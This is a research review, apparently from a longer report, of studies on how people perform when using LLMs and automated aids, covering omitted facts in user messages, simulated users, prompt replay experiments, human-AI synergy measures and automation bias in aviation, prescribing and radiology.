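The percentages show how often each model made the right triage decision. With the questionnaire, the two models were about equally accurate. The missing answers lowered ChatGPT's accuracy by 17.5 percentage points and DeepSeek's by only 6.2, although the patients and the omissions were the same. How much an incomplete message lowers accuracy therefore depends on the model as well as on the person who wrote it, and a test that supplies all the facts would not reveal this difference.

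People leave out important facts in other fields too. In *LexPilot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a pilot study on legal advice with 16 undergraduates, eight of them law students. Each student spent two minutes reading a plaintiff's claims and the facts of a real Chinese civil case. With the text hidden, the student then wrote to a legal assistant as if they were the plaintiff, describing the case from memory and asking whether the claims would succeed.

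Legal experts had marked the details that mattered to the dispute. The law students included 86.6 percent of these details and the other students 68.1 percent, although the other students' messages were nearly as long. The gap evidently came more from which facts the laypeople chose than from how much they wrote. But each group had only eight people, and they were recalling a stranger's case after two minutes of reading. The law students may have remembered more because the facts fit a pattern they already knew. Real plaintiffs lived through their disputes and are less likely to forget the facts, though they may still not know which ones matter to a court.

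Zhang and colleagues also gave three LLMs questions that lacked essential details. The models told the user that something important was missing only 4.2 to 7.3 percent of the time. In more than a third of cases, they went straight to predicting the verdict.

The researchers then built a larger test from 432 court judgments, with a complete and an incomplete version of each consultation. They tested ten models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, both released in 2026. With the incomplete version, the models' verdict predictions were on average about 24 percent less accurate, even when the models could ask for the missing facts. This was partly because the models failed to notice that anything was missing. But even when the researchers required them to ask a question, the best model asked a relevant, answerable one in only 74 percent of cases.

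Another LLM played the client and answered those questions. It had the key facts and was told to answer only what the model asked. The 24 percent loss therefore occurred with an unusually helpful client, since a real one might misunderstand the question, give a vague answer or lose patience.

### Why exams and simulated patients didn't predict the result

Companies often test medical chatbots with exam questions or with LLMs that play patients, because both are much cheaper than trials with people. Bean and colleagues checked whether either method would have predicted their results.

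The exam used 236 questions from MedQA, which is based on medical licensing exams, that mentioned conditions relevant to the scenarios. The models usually scored above 60 percent, roughly the pass mark for a human candidate. But a model's score on a topic was a poor guide to how well people did with its help on the matching scenario. In several cases, a model scored over 80 percent on the questions while fewer than 20 percent of the people using it answered correctly on the scenario.

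This is less surprising because, in an exam question, the examiner has already picked out the important symptoms, described them in medical language and provided a short list of answers. The model doesn't have to find out anything or explain its answer to a worried person. The lack of a correlation is weaker evidence than the gap itself because some topics had very few questions, including six on tinnitus and ten on subarachnoid haemorrhage. Chance alone could make a model look strong or weak on those topics.

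Simulated patients seem closer to the real task because they have to hold a conversation. The researchers had GPT-4o read each scenario and play a patient with no medical knowledge, who asked one of the three models for help and then answered the same two questions. They ran 300 of these conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in 57.3 percent, both well above the rates for human participants.

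Simulated patients who always scored too high could still be useful if their scores showed which scenarios were hard. To check this, the researchers fitted a line relating the simulated patients' scores to the human scores across scenarios. A slope of 1 would mean that when the simulated patients scored ten points higher on one scenario than on another, people also scored ten points higher. For courses of action, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33, depending on the model. For conditions, they were between −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulation was no guide to where people would struggle.

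One reason is that the simulated patients varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. Real people differ in what they notice, what they leave out and how much they trust the reply. Instructing GPT-4o to have no medical knowledge also doesn't remove its knowledge, which may affect the symptoms it mentions.

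Researchers have found similar problems outside medicine. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), a growing body of research shows that LLMs that simulate users write in a predictable, cooperative and well-organised way. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulators with real users on coding and writing tasks and found a large gap in behaviour.

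A more capable model doesn't reliably make a more realistic simulated user either. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found this by comparing the behaviour of 31 simulators with that of 451 people who worked through 165 non-medical tasks with an AI agent. The simulated users also gave more positive feedback than the people did, so a developer who relied on them would probably overestimate how well the product worked.

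*VeriSim* (2026) adds realistic flaws to the way simulated patients communicate, and human evaluators rated its conversations 4.05 out of 5 for realism. But a conversation can look realistic to an expert and still be a poor guide to what patients will do. The Oxford trial used a stricter test, comparing simulated and human scores on the same scenarios. It tried only one model and one set of instructions for its simulated patients, so a better simulator might pass. Adam Mahdi, one of the trial's senior researchers, concluded in a University of Oxford statement (2026) that "We cannot rely on standardised tests alone".

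### Do the results still hold?

The most common objection to the Oxford trial is that its models date from 2024. The Decoder adds that the trial included no reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The researchers also connected to the models directly, without the background instructions a commercial chatbot normally has. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would probably score higher on medical tests, but say it is unclear whether users would benefit.

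Their own figures support some of that caution. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases, so better medical knowledge could add only about five points. Any large improvement for users would have to come from how a model asks questions and presents its answer. Newer models may well be better at both, but an exam score wouldn't measure those skills. Better knowledge could help a lot more with choosing a course of action, where the models were often wrong even with all the facts.

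Another objection is that participants earned only £2.25 and had no personal reason to care about the answer. Low effort could explain part of the gap between the models alone and the people using them. But it poorly explains why people using LLMs did worse than the control group, because the researchers assigned participants to groups at random and low pay should have affected every group.

The invented scenarios are a more serious limitation, and they could bias the result in either direction. A person with a real headache feels how bad it is, can answer questions that no script covers and has a strong reason to keep asking. But participants had a written description of their symptoms, while real patients have to find the words themselves. The researchers chose invented cases to avoid putting anyone at risk, and they recommend more realistic trials once models do well in trials like this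 one.

Some later studies have involved people with real medical needs. From June 2025 to April 2026, Breda and colleagues, most of them at Google, ran a study through the Fitbit app in which 13,917 unpaid volunteers discussed their own symptoms with an AI. They randomly assigned people to one of five versions of the AI. In one, the user led the conversation, and Gemini 2.0 Flash had few instructions beyond staying on health topics. The other four interviewed the user before settling on a list of possible diagnoses.

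The researchers then checked whether the AI's top five suggestions included the diagnosis the person reported getting from a health professional. The interviewing versions were right in roughly three-quarters of cases and, on average, about 28 percent more accurate than the user-led version. This is good evidence that the first loss also affects people with real symptoms, and that its size depends on how the AI runs the conversation.

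The study provides no evidence about the second loss, because the researchers scored the AI's list and not what the person concluded from it. Only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis, and some may have misremembered it or been misdiagnosed. Gemini 2.0 Flash is also an old model now.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Barr, 2026) describes a trial in which 802 American adults used an AI to prepare for a medical appointment. Some used an agent that followed a structured plan, and others used a chatbot built on the same LLM with minimal instructions. Both the patients and clinicians who didn't know which version they were rating preferred the structured agent, but the patients' ratings were not significantly correlated with the clinicians'. A company that asks users whether a conversation helped therefore won't necessarily learn whether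 a clinician would think it was good. The trial didn't test whether the preparation led to better care.

A much larger trial in China comes closer to repeating the Oxford design. It planned to enroll 6,360 adults and give each one of 48 short medical cases (Syfrah, 2025). Without any help, participants first guessed the illness and chose how urgently to seek care. They then used either DeepSeek or a search engine and answered again. Because everyone answered twice, the researchers can see whether the tool turned a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse, which the Oxford trial couldn't show. They also tested several models alone and 33 doctors on the same cases. Data collection finished in July 2025, but the clinical trial registry listing, last updated that November, contains no results.

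## How much depends on the prompt and on the user's skill?

People in the Oxford trial who had the same scenario and the same model wrote different messages and got different answers, which makes the prompt an obvious possible cause of a poor result. But a message that one model handles badly may be good enough for another, so a poor result doesn't prove that the prompt was poor. Prompt replay helps to separate the effects of prompt and model. Researchers take prompts that people wrote for one model, run them word for word on another and compare the results. Because the prompts are identical, any difference comes from the model.

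*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that used replay. Both involved making images with models already available in 2023, so the results don't apply directly to looking up facts or diagnosing a problem.

### Replaying prompts on another model

In December 2023, 1,893 people tried to recreate a picture by describing it to an image generator. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of 15 target pictures and one of three systems: DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 that secretly rewrote the person's prompts. Participants had 25 minutes to submit at least ten prompts. They earned $4, plus $8 if their best image was among the top fifth. The systems did not retain earlier attempts, so every prompt had to work on its own.

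The researchers scored the images with CLIP, a neural network that turns pictures into lists of numbers, giving similar pictures similar lists. The score is the cosine similarity of two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The same prompt can produce a good image one time and a poor one the next, so the researchers generated ten images from each prompt and averaged their scores.

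People using DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher on average than people using DALL-E 2, a small gain of about 0.19 standard deviations. Their prompts were also 24 percent longer. The extra words were probably descriptive, because the share of nouns and adjectives hardly changed. The gain could therefore have come from the better model, the longer prompts or both.

Jahani and colleagues split it with an equation. Q is the quality of the image, θ₁ and θ₂ are the capacities of the old and new models, s is the user's skill, and x₁ and x₂ are the effort that users put into their prompts with each model:

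Gain = [Q(θ₂, s, x₁) − Q(θ₁, s, x₁)] + [Q(θ₂, s, x₂) − Q(θ₂, s, x₁)]

The first bracket is the model effect, the improvement from running the old prompts on the new model. The second is the prompting effect, the further improvement from using prompts that people wrote for the new model. Both brackets contain the quality of the old prompts on the new model. No participant saw those results, so they come from replay.

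The table gives results for this task and a second one, in which people designed logos. All gains are relative to DALL-E 2 users' prompts run on DALL-E 2, and the two tasks use different scales.

| | Copying a picture | Designing a logo |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompts on the new model | +0.0084 | +0.748 |
| New prompts on the old model | +0.0020 | −0.0125 |
| New prompts on the new model | +0.0164 | +0.8075 |
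| Share of the gain from the model | 51% | 92.7% |
| Share of the gain from the prompts | 48% | 7.2% |

When people used a model to copy a picture, the new model and the new prompts contributed about equally to the improvement. But the new prompts barely helped the old model, since a detailed description only helps a model that can follow it, and the difference of 0.0020 could easily be due to chance. The even split therefore depends on how credit is assigned. If the researchers had credited the new prompts with what they added to the old model, and the new model with the rest, the prompts' share would have been about 12 percent. In a 2025 preprint of the paper, Jahani and colleagues call the split a simplifying abstraction and note that the two effects may interact.

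For the logo task, in mid-2025, 1,857 people used the same models to work from short briefs, such as one for a family brewery in Vermont that wanted a pine tree, hops and barley. There was no target to match, so an LLM compared pairs of logos and picked the one that suited the brief better. People using DALL-E 3 again wrote prompts about a quarter longer, but this time nearly all the gain came from the model, and the prompts' small contribution could be due to chance. Jahani and colleagues conclude that prompts matter more when there is a definite goal.

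A medical question, like copying a picture and unlike designing a logo, has a more or less definite answer. But people copying a picture could compare every attempt with the target. Marta, the traveller with the sore calf, has no correct diagnosis to compare with the chatbot's reply, so she could write ten prompts without learning which was best.

The prompting effect also doesn't measure users' skill. The researchers assigned people to models at random, so the two groups were equally skilled on average. DALL-E 3 users wrote fuller prompts because of the model they had. A DALL-E 2 user who stopped adding detail may have noticed that the detail made no difference.

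### What happens with text

According to MIT Sloan, the researchers think the same pattern will apply to writing and coding, but they tested neither. Some evidence on text comes from companies that have to move applications between LLMs. *Prompt Migration* (2025) argues that developers must adapt their prompts when the model changes, because the new model behaves differently. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) reports a test in which this was unnecessary. Its researchers ran a prompt tuned for Claude 3 Haiku on Nova 2 Lite, then tried to improve it for the new model, both by hand and automatically. None of the rewritten prompts was clearly better than the original. Some automatically written ones reduced errors on one set of questions by making the model decline to answer more often, but lowered accuracy on another set.

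This prompting effect is much smaller than the one for copied pictures. But a prompt that developers have already refined is probably more robust than the first message from a worried person with a sore leg.

The ChatBench data from Chang and colleagues include messages from ordinary people, so they allow the opposite comparison to replay, in which the model stays the same and the prompt changes. The model gets the full exam question when it works alone and the participant's own message when it helps a person. Participants could see the question but couldn't copy and paste it. Only 34 percent of their conversations went the way a benchmark assumes, where the user restates the question almost exactly, the model answers and the user submits that answer.

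Chang and colleagues then looked at conversations in which the user got a question wrong although the model alone had answered it correctly in all 50 attempts. There were over 300 such conversations with GPT-4o and 116 with Llama-3.1-8B. The team used GPT-4o to classify what the model had told the user in each one.

| What the model told the user | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 36% | 23% |
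| A wrong answer | 21% | 43% |
| No clear answer | 43% | 34% |

In most of these failures, then, the user never received the right answer, so couldn't have rejected it. Users often asked a related but different question, for example by leaving out information a maths problem needed. In 69 percent of the GPT-4o failures and 58 percent of the Llama failures, the user's first real prompt wasn't a near-exact version of the exam question. In the rest, it was near-exact, so a changed question can't explain every failure.

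People's own wording sometimes helped. Chang and colleagues also examined questions that the model alone got right less than 10 percent of the time but the user answered correctly. In nearly half of those conversations, the model had given the user the right answer, so the full exam question isn't always the best prompt. Because this analysis included only questions that users answered correctly, it doesn't show how often a user's wording helps.

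### One ability or two?

Some users may be better than others at getting good answers from an AI and recognising bad ones. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, used the ChatBench data to test whether this ability is separate from general competence at the task. Their data cover 667 people and 11,008 answers. Each person answered three questions alone and later nine with either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B, which Chang and colleagues had assigned at random.

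Raw scores would be misleading because some people got easier questions. Riedl and Weidmann therefore used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's ability and the difficulty of the questions together. It works with log-odds, where 0 means a 50 percent chance of a correct answer, 1 means about 73 percent and 2 about 88 percent. The model has one line for each condition:

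Log-odds of a correct answer, alone = θ − β

Log-odds of a correct answer, with AI = κ − (β + γ)

Here θ is the person's solo ability and κ is their ability when working with the AI. The parameter β is the question's difficulty for people working alone, and γ is how much that difficulty changes when they have the AI. The boost a person gets is κ − θ. It depends on how they write the prompt, question the reply and decide whether to accept it, but also on what the AI contributes, so κ isn't purely a property of the person.

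A model that gave each person two abilities, one for working alone and one for working with the AI, predicted held-out answers clearly better than a model with one. This suggests working with an AI takes more than general competence. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.34, with an interval from 0.15 to 0.54. Among people who had answered six questions alone instead of three, it was 0.64 (0.48 to 0.79), which is probably the better estimate because six questions measure solo ability more precisely. Squaring 0.64 gives 0.41, so solo ability would account for about 41 percent of the variation in how well people do with the AI, and other factors would account for the rest.

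On average, people gained 16 percentage points with Llama and 24 with GPT-4o. The intervals for the two models overlap, so GPT-4o's advantage isn't certain. Practice from the first round, which everyone did alone, doesn't explain the gains. Some participants did a second round alone before they got the AI, and they did slightly worse in it, perhaps because they were tired.

Solo ability also mattered less once people had the AI. A one-unit advantage in log-odds when working alone shrank to 0.46 with the AI. The weakest users gained the most, partly because the strongest had little room to improve on a multiple-choice test. But users still differed a lot. If the average person gets a question right 75 percent of the time with the AI, Riedl and Weidmann's estimate of the spread implies that someone one standard deviation above average would get it right about 87 percent of the time, and someone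 one standard deviation below about 58 percent.

### Working out what the AI knows

To find out what the better users were doing, Riedl and Weidmann had GPT-4.1 rate people's messages from 0 to 5 for signs of theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows or intends. These signs included giving the model background it lacked, checking an interpretation, and pointing out a possible mistake.

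People with higher ratings for theory of mind did better with the AI. The ratings had no clear link with how well people did alone, but that estimate was also positive and its interval was wide, so a weaker link may exist. The extra benefit with the AI was only just distinguishable from zero (0.65, with an interval from 0.02 to 1.26), although a narrower definition of theory of mind gave a stronger result. Ratings also varied from question to question for the same person, and the AI's reply tended to be better when a person's rating was higher than usual. A fixed characteristic, such as experience with chatbots, would not easily explain this.

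A simpler explanation is that complete prompts get better replies. Riedl and Weidmann instructed GPT-4.1 to give a low rating to anyone who writes "answer this question" without including the question. That prompt is underspecified, which explains its failure without any appeal to theory of mind. When they adjusted for the length, wording and spelling of the messages, the link between the ratings and better replies grew stronger, but none of those adjustments measures whether the messages contained the necessary facts. They accept that a well-specified prompt might get a better reply whether or not the user had thought about what information the AI had, and that their design can't establish a cause.

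Self-rated skill seems to be a poor substitute for measured skill. Jung, Jeon and Babon-Ayeng (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems*, asked 85 people to find five ways to cut a household's energy use with help from GPT-4o, and grouped them by their self-rated knowledge of energy use and of AI. The groups differed significantly on only one of 20 measures, about what chance alone would produce. With groups this small, the study could easily have missed real differences, but the result doesn't support the idea that people who consider themselves good with AI get more out of it.

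### Did people do better than the AI alone?

Riedl and Weidmann report that people using GPT-4o beat GPT-4o alone, which would be synergy. That depends on which of Chang and colleagues' two solo tests they use, and they chose the letter-only one. Averaging the results over all 396 questions gives these scores:

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, letter only | 71% | 39% |
| Model alone, free text | 87% | 64% |
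| People using the model | 78% | 69% to 73% |

People using GPT-4o score 7 points higher than the letter-only score but 9 points lower than the free-text score. The free-text score is the fairer comparison, because people using the chatbot also got written-out answers. With Llama, people score higher in both comparisons.

The same choice also weakens the finding that people improved even on questions the AI couldn't solve alone. Riedl and Weidmann classified questions by the letter-only score. On high-school mathematics, GPT-4o got 49 percent right that way but 85 percent when it could write freely, so it could evidently solve many of the questions classified as unsolvable. On those questions, the user may just have adopted the AI's correct answer.

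Riedl and Weidmann did find some evidence of synergy. In a separate analysis based on free-text scores, they looked at questions that the person and the model would each probably get wrong alone. On these questions, the pairs beat the more accurate partner by 4.6 points (interval 0.9 to 8.1). So a conversation can produce a right answer that neither was likely to reach alone, but the overall gain of 16 to 24 points is mostly evidence of augmentation.

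### Why users gained here and lost in the Oxford trial

People in ChatBench did much better with an LLM than without one. In the Oxford trial, people with an LLM were less likely to name a relevant condition than the control group. These results conflict less than they seem to, because a chatbot can be much better than no help and still be worse than a good website. ChatBench participants were told not to use outside tools, so those without an LLM had no help, while the Oxford control group had the internet.

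Goh and colleagues' trial fits this explanation, since the doctors without GPT-4 still had their usual reference sources and the gain from GPT-4 was small. The Chinese trial also records unaided answers, so it should show more directly how much the choice of comparison matters.

ChatBench participants also had a short exam question to work from, and nearly everything in it mattered. They often changed the wording, but they could go back to the text for a missing number. Oxford participants had to work out for themselves which facts to pass on. ChatBench participants were therefore more likely to give the model the question intact, although the failed conversations show that they often didn't.

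Multiple choice then makes the reply easier to use. If a chatbot's answer to a maths problem isn't among the four options, the user knows something has gone wrong and can ask again. Even a user who learns nothing has a one-in-four chance of guessing correctly. The Oxford participants had no list of options when they named conditions.

Multiple choice can't be the whole explanation, because participants in the Oxford study also did no better than the control group at choosing among five courses of action. But the models were weak at that task even on their own, so participants had less to gain from using them. On ChatBench's maths and physics questions, by contrast, GPT-4o alone was right 73 to 99 percent of the time when it could write freely.

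Pay probably explains little of the difference between the ChatBench and Oxford results. ChatBench participants earned ten cents for each correct answer, while the Oxford trial paid a flat fee. But when Chang and colleagues compared pilot studies with and without the bonus, the bonus raised accuracy by only about 3 points.

Nobody has varied these features one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown. In both studies, people using GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o alone, but the gap was far larger for naming conditions in the Oxford trial. An organisation that wants to predict how its own users will fare should therefore ask which study its service resembles, since a homework helper is close to ChatBench and a symptom checker is much closer to the Oxford trial.

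### If some users do better, are the others at fault?

Someone could easily use Riedl and Weidmann's findings to blame users, by arguing that if some people get good results from a model, then the model works and the others are using it badly.

The data can't identify which users are unskilled. Each person answered three questions alone, so the uncertainty about one person's solo ability was about as large as the spread between people. Riedl and Weidmann make no claims about individuals for this reason. Their evidence that people differ can help someone design a product, but not decide whether a particular customer was careless.

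A high score with an AI may also come from trust rather than skill. Riedl and Weidmann applied their approach to an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people judged reviews or answered logic questions. Most participants saw an AI's answer and an explanation but couldn't talk to it. Compared with unaided people, they did better on average when the AI was right and worse on all 23 questions it got wrong. On two of the three tasks, people differed nearly as much in how far they deferred to the AI as in their judgement. The AI was right on 84 percent of the reviews, so somebody who accepted every answer would have scored 84 percent without reading any reviews, but would look like a poor user if the AI got worse.

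A third difficulty is deciding what counts as ignoring good advice. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that in 8.6 percent of cases, a person who would have been right alone ends up wrong with GPT-4o. They say most of these cases happen "despite correct advice". But the error rates they use for the advice, 31 percent for GPT-4o and 58 percent for Llama, are close to the models' letter-only error rates. "Correct advice" therefore seems to mean that the model could answer the question alone. Chang and colleagues' conversations show that this is very different from giving the user the right answer. Riedl and Weidmann call the problem "interaction friction" and don't blame the user.

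Even a perfect measure of skill wouldn't settle who is at fault. Suppose another passenger on Marta's flight, Ivo, has the same symptoms. He tells the chatbot about the swelling and the flight, and it tells him to go to hospital. Comparing the two shows that Marta's omission made a difference, but not that she should have known better. Ivo may have mentioned the flight only because his sister once had a clot.

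The comparison also doesn't show that the model was good enough. Ivo's skill matters only because this model relies on the user to volunteer the facts. Riedl and Weidmann similarly observe that people adapt to current models but the models don't yet adapt to them, and suggest training models to respond better to what a user does and doesn't understand. If the chatbot asked everyone with a sore calf about swelling and recent travel, Marta and Ivo would get the same advice, so there would be no reason to call her the worse user.

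## Why do people accept wrong answers from a machine?

A user who describes a problem fully, as Ivo did, can still get a wrong answer and then has to notice the mistake alone. Many users miss it, as happened in some of the failed ChatBench conversations. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied why people go along with a machine's mistakes, beginning with cockpit computers.

### From cockpits to prescriptions

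Airlines automated their planes partly to reduce human error. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) looked for new errors that automation might cause. They had pilots who were used to computerised cockpits fly scenarios with opportunities for omission and commission errors. The pilots made both kinds, according to *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009), a review that credits the team with the term "automation bias". When the pilots later explained their decisions, they also tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. Users may therefore give an investigator a sincere but false account of why they trusted a machine.

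Skitka then tested 80 students on a simpler flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching a map and gauges. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always right.

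On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 events out of 100, compared with 83.7 for those without it. They got about 11 more events right where the aid was correct and about 6 fewer where it was wrong.

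A similar aid in medicine is clinical decision support, software that advises doctors and nurses as they work. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) studied the alerts that appear when a doctor orders a risky drug. They asked 120 Australian medical students in their last two years of training to prescribe for nine invented patients. Each patient's list of medicines included one that was dangerous for that patient.

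Three scenarios had no alerts, and three had correct ones. In the other three, the software failed to flag the dangerous medicine and flagged a safe one instead. A drug reference that could settle the matter was always available on screen.

| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the dangerous medicine (omission error) | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out a safe medicine (commission error) | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

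But in 8.3 percent of scenarios, the students overrode a correct alert and prescribed the dangerous medicine. Some gave reasons such as "patient usual dose". The same group therefore relied on the software too much in some cases and too little in others.

### How to plant an error

Waiting for a real machine to make a mistake is slow, and its mistakes may fall on the hardest cases, where people would have struggled anyway. Researchers therefore plant errors. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, did this with 27 radiologists, and their experiment shows the usual steps:

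1. Choose cases with a known answer. The researchers used 50 mammograms, which the radiologists had to rate on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast X-ray looks.
2. Prepare the machine's advice and decide where it will be wrong. The radiologists saw a suggested category for every image and believed that it came from an AI.
3. Give people some experience of good advice. The first ten suggestions were all correct.
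4. Mix wrong advice with right advice. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.
5. Compare people's answers on the cases with wrong advice with their answers on cases with right advice or none.

The share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly fell steeply when the suggestion was wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
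| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost identically when the AI's suggestions were correct. A hospital that checked its staff only when the AI was working well would therefore miss that experience gave some protection when it failed. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was.

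According to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged as a limitation that they didn't have radiologists read the images without AI. Nobody knows, therefore, how many of the 12 the radiologists would have misjudged anyway.

### Doctors and chatbots

A chatbot gives reasons as well as an answer, which might make its mistakes easier to catch or more persuasive. In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues tested this with 44 doctors in Pakistan (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

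The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult their normal reference sources and recommendations from GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned half of the doctors to receive GPT-4o's original recommendations. For the other half, they inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 percent of the participants in both groups consulted the chatbot.

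According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the scoring resembled that of Goh and colleagues' trial, with points for the reasoning as well as the final diagnosis. Doctors given unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9 percent, and those given recommendations with planted errors averaged 73.3 percent. The adjusted difference was 14 points, with an interval from 8.3 to 19.7. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1 percent of cases with the errors.

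These averages probably understate how much an error affects a doctor who reads it. Three of the six recommendations were the same in both groups. If the whole loss fell on the other three, it was about 28 points per altered case, and doctors who never opened the recommendations can't have contributed to it. The trial shows that errors can still mislead doctors after 20 hours of training, but not that the training was useless, because every participant had it.

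### Members of the public and "I don't know"

People who don't know an answer can also decline to give one. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants that tested whether AI changes that decision. The six questions were about small visual details in films, such as what vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. She drives a blue Toyota Aygo, but the answer from Step 3.5 Flash, the model used in the experiments, was a Fiat 500.

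The researchers picked questions that this model nearly always got wrong. Three newer systems, including GPT-5.5, answered most of them correctly, but all three failed on the question about Monica's car. In the first experiment, participants could ask the live model each question. In the next three, participants who asked for advice saw an answer the model had given earlier. In the last experiment, the advice appeared without their asking.

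In the second experiment, people declined to answer 44 percent of the questions when they had no AI and 3 percent when they had it. Across all five experiments, when no money was at stake, these rates ranged from 17 to 44 percent without AI and from 1 to 6 percent with it. Advice that appeared automatically had much the same effect as advice that people requested.

Accuracy fell as well. In the three experiments where the researchers scored it, people without AI got 27.5 percent of all questions right and people with AI got 9.2 percent, again with no money at stake. In one of the experiments, people without AI were right on about 41 percent of the questions they chose to answer, and people with AI on about 11 percent, so the drop wasn't just because people with AI attempted questions that others skipped. Some people with AI must have given up answers they knew or could have guessed. They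 were also far more confident, rating their certainty at 76 out of 100 on average, compared with 30 for people without AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues then offered some participants 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. "I don't know" cost nothing. These participants asked the AI for help less often (4.5 times instead of 5.3 in one experiment) and got more questions right, but never as many as people without AI. Even when every question came with a reminder of the payments, people with AI declined to answer only 7 or 8 percent of the time, compared with about 40 percent for people without it.

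### Why people go along

Researchers have proposed several explanations for automation bias, and the evidence for them is uneven.

One explanation is that people accept the machine's output to save effort. Lyell and colleagues cite studies in which people who checked less of the available information followed more wrong advice. But they also cite studies in which people looked at all the information they needed and still followed the machine, an effect known as "looking but not seeing". Skitka's study also provides evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. Students with the aid reported trying just as hard as those without it and did no better at the joystick task, so any effort they saved didn't show up elsewhere.

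People may also accept a machine's wrong answers because they have learned to trust it from its good record, which is the reason to begin an experiment with correct advice. Lyell and colleagues warn that very accurate automation makes people less likely to catch the failures that remain. Knowing that a system can fail seems to make people more careful. In *Check the box!*, a study of software that ranks job applicants, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) found that people checked more of the underlying data after learning that the system could make errors. In a second experiment by Skitka, students who had learned about automation bias followed 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students with ordinary training.

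That training didn't reduce omission errors, perhaps because a wrong instruction gives the user something to check, while an event the aid misses gives no signal. Trust can't fully explain why people accept wrong answers either. Skitka's students underestimated the aid's reliability and still followed it. Alberdi and colleagues found that computer prompts led some mammogram readers into errors even when the readers said they distrusted the tool.

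Many human-factors researchers have held that automation bias occurs only when people have several things to do at once. In an eye-tracking experiment described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers looked at cancers less often and for less time when the AI failed to mark them, and the median share of cancers they caught fell from 71 to 39 percent. This supports a role for attention, but attention can shift without a second task. The students Lyell and colleagues studied had only one task, and neither interruptions nor longer cases made them more likely to follow wrong alerts. This is weak evidence that workload doesn't matter, because the longer cases were hardly any harder and the students' half-finished order stayed on screen during an interruption.

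Workload can also cause errors that look like misplaced trust. A tool that marks every possible tumour will mark many harmless spots, and Alberdi and colleagues point out that dismissing them takes time and concentration. A tired reader may then overlook a correctly marked cancer in a cluster of obvious false alarms. The tool has contributed to this error, even though the reader did not accept any wrong advice.

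The last common explanation is diffused responsibility, the tendency to do less when somebody else seems to be in charge. Skitka found that students who felt they could offload responsibility to the aid made more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation, and students who had relied on the aid may have reported feeling that way afterwards. Attempts to make people feel responsible have had mixed results. When Mosier and colleagues told pilots that they would be accountable, performance did not change significantly, although pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors. Kupfer and colleagues told people that they were responsible for the hiring decision, but this didn't increase checking either. In Skitka's simulator, adding a second person to share the monitoring did not change the number of errors.

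The payments in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments changed behaviour, so motivation matters to some extent. But the experiments don't show whether people declined fewer questions because they trusted the AI, because having an answer made it feel easy to commit, or because fluent text removed the doubt that would have made them pause.

### What a planted error can attribute

When researchers plant an error in a machine's advice, the advice is wrong by design, and the user who accepts it could have rejected it. Whether the error can be attributed to the machine and its acceptance to the user still depends on what the researchers compare and on the choices they made for both the machine and the user.

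When Lyell and colleagues' software failed to flag a dangerous medicine, 77.8 percent of students prescribed it, compared with 49.1 percent when there were no alerts at all. If the software's failure never prevented an error, about 63 percent of these omission errors (49.1 ÷ 77.8) would have happened anyway, and the failure accounts for the other 37 percent. For commission errors, in which students left out safe medicines after a false alert, the same calculation attributes 88 percent to the alert. The calculation can't identify which students would have made the same error without the software's failure.

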